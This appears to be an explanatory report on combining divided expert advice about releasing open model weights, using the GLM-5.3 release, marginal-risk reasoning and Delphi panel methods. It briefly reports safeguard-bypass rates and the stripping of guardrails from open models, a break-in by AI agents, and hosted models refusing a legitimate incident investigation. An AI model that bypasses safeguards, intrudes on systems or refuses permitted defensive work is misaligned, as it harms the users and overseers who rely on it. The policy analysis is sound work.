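# Combining divided expert judgment on whether to release frontier AI model weights

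## What is being decided when a model's weights might be published?

Companies that train powerful AI models have to decide who may use each model and in what form. One option is to publish the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds to input. Experts who advise on whether to publish often disagree about how likely various harms are and which harms and benefits should count. Researchers have long studied how to turn such disagreement into collective advice through repeated anonymous surveys, structured discussion, and voting rules, whose limits mathematicians have proved. Publishing weights is a hard case for all these methods because nobody can undo it.

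GLM-5.3, a Chinese model whose release in August 2026 set off a public dispute, has 753 billion weights. Anyone with the file of weights and enough computing hardware can run a model without its developer's knowledge. A model has *open weights* when its developer publishes that file for anyone to download, run and modify. The term is narrower than "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many developers who publish weights keep back the training data and much of the code. The usual alternative to open weights is hosted access, where the weights stay on the developer's computers and users send requests through a website, an app or a programming interface.

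The two arrangements differ in how much control the developer keeps after launch. A developer that hosts its model can monitor requests for signs of misuse, block some of them, close accounts, repair a safeguard when someone finds a way around it, and withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats these powers as permanently lost once the weights are out. A published model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but someone who holds the weights can often train it away. CAISI (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, likewise noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3's predecessor, that people who run a model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however well it resists manipulative prompts. Further training for a harmless purpose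 can also accidentally weaken a model's safety training without anyone noticing. Engineers are trying to build models that resist tampering, but according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, a recent preprint found no current method that withstands every attack.

Copies also spread fast. *GLM-5.3*, a technical note from the Italian firm noze, reports that the model had been downloaded 94,403 times by 2 September, about a week after the files appeared. It also reports several compressed versions, made by outside programmers, that run on smaller machines. Deleting the original files would not have removed any of these copies.

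A developer can host a model this year and publish its weights next year, but it cannot take back weights it has already published. Waiting therefore has some value whenever better evidence is on its way. But waiting also does harm that nobody can undo. A hospital or a volunteer software project that could have used the model to find its own security flaws goes without it in the meantime, and an attacker may find those flaws first.

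### Options between publishing and withholding

The mildest restriction is delay. The developer sets a later publication date and uses the interval to test the model, and it can also give early access to people who repair software. Anthropic, a US developer of closed models, gave this kind of early access in April 2026, when it offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations under the name Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's later analysis of the Chinese model GLM-5.3, reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

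Screened access resembles early access but can continue indefinitely. Anthropic makes Mythos 5, a model without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, available only to vetted organisations, and OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme that gives security partners access to the company's cyber models. Hosted access allows the general public to use a model while the developer keeps the weights and monitors the traffic.

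Under conditional release, the developer publishes the weights with a licence that restricts some uses. As noze reads it, GLM-5.3's licence lets almost everyone use, alter and sell the model freely. But firms that rent out access to models and have revenue above 10 billion dollars over twelve months must first pass a security review by the developer, Z.ai. A condition like this can bind a large cloud company, but it does little to stop a criminal who already has the file. Özcan and colleagues doubt that licences reliably restrain institutions either, citing the alleged use of Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

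A developer can also take several of these options in turn. Many experts favour a staged release, in which a model starts closed and becomes more accessible as evidence of its safety builds up.

### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The company built it from the same base model as June's GLM-5.2, but gave it longer and more varied further training. The developers wrote on the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's skill in cybersecurity grew faster than they had expected. They reported results on CyberGym, which tests finding and confirming software flaws, and on two tests of turning flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3, in the table below, was the leading open-weight model at the time.

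| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed out of 869 (six-hour limit) | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 |

These are Z.ai's own figures and need some care. Baptista and Chen, who covered the announcement for Reuters, attribute the last column to Mythos 5, but the model card labels it Fable 5 (the version with safeguards) "w/ fallback". Z.ai also adjusted the six-hour limit for how fast each model produces text, so it is not six hours of clock time. The main pattern is that GLM-5.3 had caught up with the leading closed models at finding flaws but was still well behind at exploiting them. This does not depend on either detail, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to Anthropic's model on the first two tests and above it on the third.

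Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that selected security partners would work with the model in controlled environments during that time. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that this was, to Wagner's knowledge, the first time a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as the reason for delaying open weights. Z.ai also promised to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. It could enforce that promise only on its own service, and it acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model after publication.

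The company announced the release of the weights on the evening of 28 August, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report published the next day. The Italian note dates the files to 25 August, so some users may have had them before the announcement.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already warned in *The Defender’s Window*, a post of 17 August, that an open-weight model due at the end of the month "seems likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The post links to GLM-5.3 without naming it, as The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* confirms. Brockman proposed faster defence, with AI tools for every security team. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter with many co-signatories, recommends the same approach. Neither text calls for government restrictions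 on open weights.

Anthropic followed with its own assessment on 29 September. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attempts failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors, but acknowledged that defenders could benefit too. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so outside confirmation is useful. CAISI had provided some on 17 September, when it published an assessment that ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The bypass rates matter less than they seem to, because a skilled user with the weights could have removed the safeguards even if every simple technique had failed.

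Supporters of open models read the episode differently. Z.ai argued that small security teams and volunteer programmers need strong defensive tools as much as large firms do. Supporters could cite Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents after closed models declined to help. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, suggested that the alarm might exceed the threat and ended with "Keep the new models coming!" It cited a joint US and UK test in which Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome on any of 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models, with safeguards off, did so on an average of 20. That result is reassuring about Kimi K3 but is much weaker evidence about GLM-5.3, which scored 22 points higher on the same benchmark in Z.ai's tests.

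Nathan Lambert, a prominent writer on open models, argued on 6 October that more than a month had passed without a serious attack that anyone had publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 (reported in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The absence of such attacks is weak evidence of safety, because attribution is difficult when an attacker runs a model privately. By the end of the month, after a series of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities, Lambert was reconsidering the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), though he was still inclined to see the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working.

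### Marginal risk and a baseline that moves

Much of this quarrel is about a comparison. The *marginal risk* of a release is the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

A dangerous model may add little risk if equally dangerous ones are already available, and the amount it adds can depend on the task. By Z.ai's scores, GLM-5.3 beat Kimi K3, which was already freely available, by 4.5 percentage points at finding flaws and by 22.2 points on ExploitBench. Test scores don't measure harm, and no formula converts them into it. Still, two experts could honestly draw different conclusions from these scores, with one reporting a small marginal risk because they were thinking about finding flaws and the other a large one because they were thinking about attacks.

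The baseline also changes with every release. On 14 August the relevant comparison was Kimi K3. A developer seeking advice in September about a model exactly as capable as GLM-5.3 would have had to compare it with GLM-5.3 itself, and by these scores it would have added nothing. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, had drawn a similar but more general conclusion in June, arguing that the debate over restricting one closed model no longer mattered because strong cyber capabilities were spreading anyway. But if rivals will publish something equivalent in five months, withholding a model still gives defenders five months, in which they can repair a good deal. And if every developer reasons that its own release adds little, the releases together can greatly increase risk without any panel having weighed the total.

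The time gained by withholding weights depends on the gap between open and closed models. CAISI and AISI both measured this gap in July 2026, and Barry measured it in October for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI published new results in December in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated the overall gap from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

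| Measured by | Ability | Open model | Closed models it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July | Overall | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Raschka, December | Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
| CAISI, July | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| AISI, July | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
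| AISI, December | Cyber | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | "broadly held" since July |

The figures differ because they come from different tests, models and ways of counting. Raschka counts back from 3 December, whereas the July figures compare release dates. On Raschka's measure, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so the lag also depends on which country's models a government cares about. All the comparisons use closed models that developers had announced or released, but laboratories may have reached the same level earlier in private.

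For cybersecurity, the estimates nonetheless agree that open models are four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. In its December result, open models were about as far behind as before, but the frontier had jumped in the spring, so danger can grow even when the gap is stable. An estimate of marginal risk should therefore be dated, because the baseline could change while a panel spends six months preparing its advice.

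### Who needs the advice, and what makes it defensible

Companies draw on expert judgment when making decisions about particular models. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how internal tests of a coming model and expert assessments led the company to conclude that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous abilities. Governments give advice through bodies such as AISI and CAISI, and also need it when they consider regulation. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. Outside panels can advise both companies and governments. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for when a developer should publish weights, so one company may publish a model that another would consider too dangerous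 to open.

Suppose a developer with a model at about the level of GLM-5.3 asks 100 experts to rank three options. OPEN means publishing the weights. HOSTED means offering the model to everyone through the developer's monitored service. VETTED means giving access only to screened organisations. The list leaves out delays and licence terms, but three options are enough to make a divided panel's rankings hard to combine.

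The panel's recommendation is *defensible* if the panel can state openly how it got from its members' views to the advice, and if it discloses how far the advice depends on the voting rule, the wording of the question and the choice of members. Wording alone can reverse the result. Members who favour HOSTED or VETTED answer no when asked whether the developer should publish the weights. But those who favour HOSTED join supporters of OPEN in answering yes when asked whether the general public should be able to use the model. Counting only first choices can select an option that most members rank last, and a panel with more security specialists, or more maintainers of free software, may well produce different totals.

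An outsider given the panel members' anonymous answers and the stated procedure should be able to reach the same recommendation. The recommendation may still be wrong, but a minister or company board that acts on it can tell which parts rest on evidence about the model and which on how the panel was put together.

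## What do the experts disagree about?

Experts can give opposite advice about a release because they dispute a fact that a test could settle, or because they agree on the facts but care about different consequences. A panel that records only their advice cannot tell which reason applies. It needs to separate five kinds of disagreement: what the measurable facts are, how likely unprecedented events are, which harms count, how to weigh harms against benefits, and who has to prove their case.

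### From measurable facts to the burden of proof

Measurement settles some disputes quickly. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, outsiders could only guess how much the model would help someone make a biological weapon. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and other leading open models did about as well. Experts don't need to vote on a result like this, though they may disagree about what follows from it.

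No test can measure the chance that a published model will help someone start a pandemic, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Experts still estimate the probability of such events, and their estimates can differ enormously. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, puts it at effectively zero. Waiting often does little to show who is right. If one expert gives a catastrophe a 5% chance within ten years and another gives it 0.1%, the first still thinks there is a 95% chance that none will happen in that time, and the second a 99.9% chance, so ten years without one would be only slight evidence for the lower estimate.

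Experts also disagree about which harms to count. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written by Concordia AI and Z.ai, cover misuse and accidents. They leave out systemic risks and the loss of human control over AI because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes these worse than closed release does. They count a wider distribution of power as a benefit of openness, but do not list the concentration of power in a few closed companies as a risk. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says both that some models might enable acute misuse even with safeguards and that others might concentrate a great deal of power if their developers keep the weights closed. The choice of harms affects the estimated marginal risk of a release, which can be negative if the harm from withholding the model is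 included.

Experts who agree on the risks and benefits of releasing a model can still disagree about how to weigh them. Suppose two experts accept that publishing a model would add a one-in-a-thousand chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack, and would let 10,000 small organisations run security checks they could not otherwise afford. One might favour publishing and the other oppose it, and further study of the model might not resolve their disagreement. Governments face the same difficulty. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that Xi Jinping's speech of July 2026 called first for openness and common benefit and then for security and controllability. In Webster's reading, the Chinese government knows that these goals can conflict and has not yet decided how to balance them.

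Experts disagree about the burden of proof, which matters most when evidence is thin. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that the law should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only when credible evidence shows that they can effectively mitigate its risks. If a model's test results are inconclusive, the commentary's rule leads to OPEN and Özcan and colleagues' rule keeps the weights private, even when both sides interpret the results the same way.

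### The main positions and their holders

In Anthropic's July 2026 statement, *Our position on open-weights models*, chief executive Dario Amodei says he fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He argues that open-weight models may pose a higher risk than closed ones because their developers permanently give up control of them. He does not want a ban on open weights, but asks for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He ranks misuse as his second-biggest worry, after the danger that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for military superiority or repression.

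The best evidence for this position is how readily people strip the safeguards from published models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models with every guardrail deliberately removed, and that hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss have appeared. Amodei adds that, in biology, an attacker with a capable enough model might quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, whereas a defence takes years to produce and distribute.

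Critics reply that a model's safeguards are one of many barriers to misuse. The AI Frontiers commentary lists others, such as banks that block transactions, security firms that fix flaws and suppliers that control the ingredients of weapons. It also said in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors negligible advantages. That is out of date for cybersecurity, where GLM-5.3 has since matched the leading closed models at finding flaws. The point about other barriers holds up better, particularly for biology, where an attacker still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work.

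People who put equal access first worry that a few companies will control a technology that everyone needs. According to *Media Monitor*, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power and treat the technology as a public good. The AI Frontiers commentary calls the alternative "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies must rent their tools from a handful of firms. As evidence, it cites how much people build when they have the weights: by August 2025, developers had shared over 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen models.

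The main reply is that published weights provide less independence than they seem to. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and retraining these models takes a lot of computing power and skill. The same requirements shut out a rural clinic. The AI Frontiers commentary itself concedes that only a few rich firms may be able to train frontier models, and that those firms may eventually stop publishing them. Hosted access could also let everyone use a model, perhaps cheaply, but the developer would stay in control, and much of this dispute is about control. Lambert (2026) began *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, by asking who should control what could become the most powerful tool humanity has ever built.

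Others defend open weights on security grounds. The industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) was published on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face, and had 235 by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). OpenAI and Google joined late, and Anthropic did not sign. The signatories acknowledge "real and distinct risks", but argue that defenders need models comparable to attackers' and that a broad community of researchers will find weaknesses that outsiders cannot detect in a closed model.

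The best evidence for this argument's claim about defenders is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in of July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its investigators needed a model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which included real attack commands. Hosted models, which Fortune (2026) later identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. By running GLM-5.2 on their own machines, the investigators did in hours what would usually take days, without sending the attacker's data or any exposed credentials outside the company. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told Fortune that open models let the company do this work without asking anyone's permission.

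This was a single incident, and Hugging Face itself wrote that it was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. VETTED could let approved investigators past the safeguards, but they would still have to send sensitive data to the developer, and an organisation under attack cannot wait for approval. The inspection argument is weaker, because weights reveal less than ordinary software's source code and, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains, can leave a model's development history opaque. Even when outsiders find a flaw, the fix reaches only users who choose to install it. Amodei also rejects the letter's assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

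Supporters of tiered release want the degree of openness to depend on demonstrated safety. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose stricter conditions for more advanced systems, and suggest that developers might one day give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. Tse and colleagues agree that open release needs a wider margin of safety, with tests that trigger concern at a lower level of capability than for a closed model. Z.ai endorsed this position three months after it published GLM-5.3.

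OpenAI's handling of gpt-oss shows that a developer can test for the relevant danger. Before releasing the model, OpenAI trained it to perform malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. But the case also shows how little one careful developer can achieve. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

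Opponents expect tiers to keep open models permanently behind. The AI Frontiers commentary argues that existing standards of reasonable care come mostly from closed developers, who can comply more easily because they keep custody of their models. Yet it would accept mandatory outside evaluation before release, as long as the developer still decided whether to release. So the two camps are closer on testing than they appear, and mainly disagree about what should happen when the tests are inconclusive.

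Commercial interests are involved in all of these disagreements. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, while Nvidia benefits from every model that creates demand for its chips. *Open-source AI without Jensen* (Lambert, 2026) says Nvidia also has reason to dislike concentration, because a few dominant customers could design their own chips and reduce its profits. The headline of *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) goes on to accuse Anthropic of wanting to ban "Everything That Makes Them Good." A panel should ask its members to declare such interests, but they cannot settle the argument, since a company can profit from saying something true.

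### Two studies of why experts disagree

It would help a panel to know which kinds of disagreement to expect. Two studies bear on this, although neither asked about open weights.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or professional experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about 10% responded. Participants rated how well they knew four machine learning concepts and four AI safety concepts, and said when, if ever, humanity should build AI that outperforms the best human scientists. They also rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading one of four randomly assigned articles.

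The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that humans could switch them off, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. They also preferred faster development. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and wanted more caution. Despite these differences, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

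Respondents who knew the safety literature less well were less worried. Only 21% said they knew the term "instrumental convergence" fairly well or well. It refers to the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying in operation. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

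Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. The survey cannot show this, because worried people may simply read more about safety, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. There were also very few of them, apparently seven, since every average Field reports for this group is a multiple of one seventh. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The articles in the survey might have tested whether information changes minds, but they produced no clear effect, and only 87 people got past them to the last part.

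Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, studied arguments instead of questionnaires. They used long interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose guests include many prominent AI researchers and executives. Two language models independently broke each guest's remarks into chains of reasoning, labeling claims about current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values separately, and another model reconciled their work. The original December 2025 version compared optimists with pessimists on human extinction and on jobs. A later version, covering episodes up to March 2026, adds AI companionship and counts the disagreements. For this version, the researchers paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one and looked for "root" disagreements, those that would remain if the two sides settled their other differences.

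| Type of claim, extinction debate | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often such claims occur |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Truong and colleagues conclude that the two sides of the AI risk debate disagree mainly about how AI will develop and what it will cause, and little about moral values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they differ over whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. Truong and colleagues also cite a months-long collaboration between opposing experts that reached the same conclusion.

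The method has limits that matter for a release panel. One host chose all the guests, and the analysis covers what they said in public, which may not be their real reasons. Language models did the coding, although two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 chains they checked. The topic also leaves little room for disagreement about values, because hardly anyone defends extinction. Advice on a release has to weigh cyberattacks against monopoly, and people can openly differ about which matters more. Such differences seem to matter in the study's example from the jobs debate. OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but two of their four root disagreements are about whether the change is desirable on balance and whether it calls for urgent policy.

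### Why a panel cannot average different concerns

Suppose three experts estimate the chance that publishing a model will lead to a major cyberattack within a year, and answer 1%, 2% and 6%. The panel can report the median, 2%, or the mean, 3%. Both are reasonable summaries because the experts answered the same question in the same unit, and if some guessed too high and others too low, their errors will partly cancel.

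This does not work for the example panel of 100 experts, in which 40 worry mainly about misuse, 35 about equal access and 25 about cyber defence. In this example, they all agree on how much harm of each type two of the options would do, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Option | Harm from misuse | Harm from concentrated power | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | 8 | 1 | 4.5 |
| HOSTED | 3 | 5 | 4.0 |

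HOSTED looks less harmful, but there is no basis for treating one point of misuse as equal to one point of concentrated power. The panel could just as well have scored concentrated power from 0 to 20. The averages would then be 5 for OPEN and 6.5 for HOSTED, which reverses the order even though nobody changed their mind. When there is only one type of harm, changing the unit cannot reverse the order, because it multiplies every option's score by the same factor.

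People may have different things in mind when they give the same score for "overall risk", and the score hides that difference without resolving it. Truong and colleagues cite earlier research in which the public judged risks mainly by how much they dreaded them, while experts' judgments followed estimates of deaths more closely.

The panel could ask its members directly how much weight each harm deserves. Suppose half answer that misuse matters four times as much as concentrated power, and half answer the reverse. The weight of concentrated power relative to misuse is then ¼ for one half and 4 for the other. The average is 2.125, and at that weight OPEN does less harm. But the weight of misuse relative to concentrated power also averages 2.125, which favours HOSTED. Members could avoid this contradiction by dividing 100 points between the two harms. Half would give misuse 80 points and half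 would give it 20, so each harm would average 50. No member believes the harms deserve equal weight, and counting attacks later could not show that equal weights were closer to the truth than the members' own answers.

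## What does a Delphi study do with a divided panel?

A Delphi study is an anonymous survey repeated over several rounds, in which experts see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own. Organisers use it when they need judgments about something nobody can yet measure and don't want the most senior or talkative experts to sway the rest. It suits questions where every expert is estimating the same quantity. Experts on open weights also disagree about which quantities matter, and repeating the survey does not remove that disagreement. Whether the study reveals it depends on what the organisers ask and how they report the answers.

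### Anonymity, feedback and rounds

RAND, a US research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the late 1940s and early 1950s to explore whether experts agreed. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, RAND researchers Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described the method's aim as obtaining the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group. Their experts estimated, from a Soviet planner's point of view, how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by a set amount.

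*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) lists three basic features of a Delphi study. Members answer separately, usually by questionnaire, and nobody learns who gave which answer. Between rounds, an organiser reports the answers to the group, usually as summary statistics. The group's final opinion is also a statistic, such as the median, so members don't have to agree on a common text.

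*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires. A panel might estimate the chance that attackers will use a newly published model in a major cyberattack within a year. Say the median answer in the first round is 3%, and the middle half of the answers (the interquartile range) runs from 1% to 8%. The organiser sends these figures to everyone. One member answered 30%, which is outside the range, so the organiser invites that member to defend or reconsider the estimate. The member might reply that small hospitals take months to install security updates. In the next round everyone reads that reason without knowing whose it is, and some may raise their estimates. The median of the last round becomes the panel's answer.

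### Evidence on accuracy

Researchers can check whether the rounds help by asking questions that have known answers. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports a series of RAND experiments that did this with UCLA students. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made the groups' estimates less accurate, while anonymous feedback usually improved them.

Thirty years later, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the published experiments and counted how often each method did better.

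| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging the answers of people who do not communicate | 12 studies | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary discussion groups | 5 studies | 1 | 2 |

Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured ways of running a group, so the benefit may come from having any structure at all. A count of wins also doesn't measure how much accuracy improved. The journal's *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* warns that there are few validation studies and that they often leave out the conditions under which people worked. Rowe and Wright noted that laboratory versions differ from the original design in features such as the panellists' expertise and the kind of feedback they get. They thought a study run to the ideal specification might do better than the ones they counted.

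All of these comparisons measure accuracy against a known answer, so they support using Delphi to estimate quantities such as how far behind open models are or how long hospitals take to patch their software. They give much less support to using it to decide whether a developer should publish a model's weights, because no later event will show which panel's recommendation was closer to the truth.

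Sackman, the method's best-known critic, also worked at RAND. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), Sackman judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted rigorous questionnaires to replace it. Sackman argued that organisers chose their "experts" unsystematically, that these experts' answers often looked no different from those of laypeople, that organisers habitually presented pooled opinion as if it were systematic prediction, and that feedback could work as group suggestion. Helmer replied that the attack rested almost entirely on misconceptions, and the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted an issue to responses in 1975.

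Rowe and Wright's count is hard to reconcile with the view that the rounds add nothing, but the worry about group suggestion is harder to dismiss. Dalkey had reported that in most cases opinions converged markedly from round to round, and convergence looks the same whether people are learning or conforming. Imagine that 40% of hospitals take over a month to install a security update. Two members of a panel of five have worked in hospitals and say 40%, and the other three guess 10%. The three may move to 40% if the two explain themselves well, or the two may move to 10% if they get tired of being the odd ones out. The panel ends up unanimous either way, but in the second case it agrees on the wrong figure.

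Helmer-Hirschberg's procedure makes conformity more likely, because only people far from the middle have to justify their answers. Organisers can reduce the pressure by asking everyone for reasons and by reporting how many members changed their answers, in which direction and why. They should also report who stopped replying, since a panel can appear to converge when its dissenters leave. Members can also misreport their views in an early round to move the others towards their own position, as voters sometimes do.

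### A median that almost nobody holds

Nine experts rate how appropriate it would be to publish a model's weights, from 1 (highly inappropriate) to 9 (highly appropriate). Their ratings are 2, 2, 2, 2, 5, 8, 8, 8 and 8. The median and mean are both 5, but only one expert gave that rating. Someone who saw only the median would think the panel was neutral, even though eight of the nine experts have strong views.

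Helmer-Hirschberg's feedback rule, under which the organiser asks panellists to defend ratings outside the interquartile range, would not help here. That range runs from 2 to 8 and includes every rating, so nobody would have to defend their answer. The rule would only draw an explanation from a lone dissenter on a panel that otherwise agreed.

Medical researchers, who often ask panels which treatments are appropriate for which patients, have a better tool. A split panel is a poor basis for choosing a treatment. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, by Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, sets out a procedure that uses the same scale from 1 to 9. These panels do not have to reach consensus, as *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* explains. The organisers measure how much the panellists agree, and disagreement is an acceptable result.

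*Accelerating diagnosis of degenerative cervical myelopathy through improved education*, the plan for a study of a spinal disease, gives the rules for a panel of nine. The panel disagrees if at least three members rate an option 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9. The option is then classed as uncertain, whatever its median rating. Without disagreement, an option is appropriate if its median is 7 or more, inappropriate if the median is 3 or less, and uncertain if the median is in between.

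In the example, four ratings are in the bottom range and four in the top, so the panel disagrees and publication counts as uncertain. Nine ratings of 5 would also count as uncertain, but the two panels need different treatment. Experts who all answer 5 may be waiting for better evidence, while the split panel may have all the evidence it wants and still disagree about what to do. An organiser should therefore report the disagreement as well as the category.

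The counting rule becomes biased when a panel has more than nine members, so researchers often measure the spread of the ratings instead. *Development of a Metric to Detect and Decrease Low-Value Prescribing*, a study of wasteful prescriptions for older people, gives the formula. The spread is the distance between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings, and the panel disagrees if it is larger than this threshold:

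threshold = 2.35 + 1.5 × (distance between the midpoint of those percentiles and 5)

For the nine ratings above, the percentiles are 2 and 8. The midpoint is 5, so the threshold is 2.35. The spread of 6 exceeds it, so the panel also counts as disagreeing under this test. The second term raises the threshold when opinion leans to one side. If the percentiles were 6 and 9, the spread would be 3 and the threshold 6.1, so the panel would count as agreeing. Most of its members would favour the option and differ only in how strongly. The same spread centred on 5 would count as disagreement. An organiser could use this test on the example panel of 100.

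Other versions of the rules can give a different verdict on the same ratings. *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* describes one in which a panel is in disagreement if it has at least one rating in the bottom range and one in the top. If eight members rate publication 8 and one rates it 2, the panel is in disagreement under that version, but publication is appropriate under the rule for nine members. The panel should choose its rule before it sees any ratings and publish the choice.

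### The study of 272 AI experts

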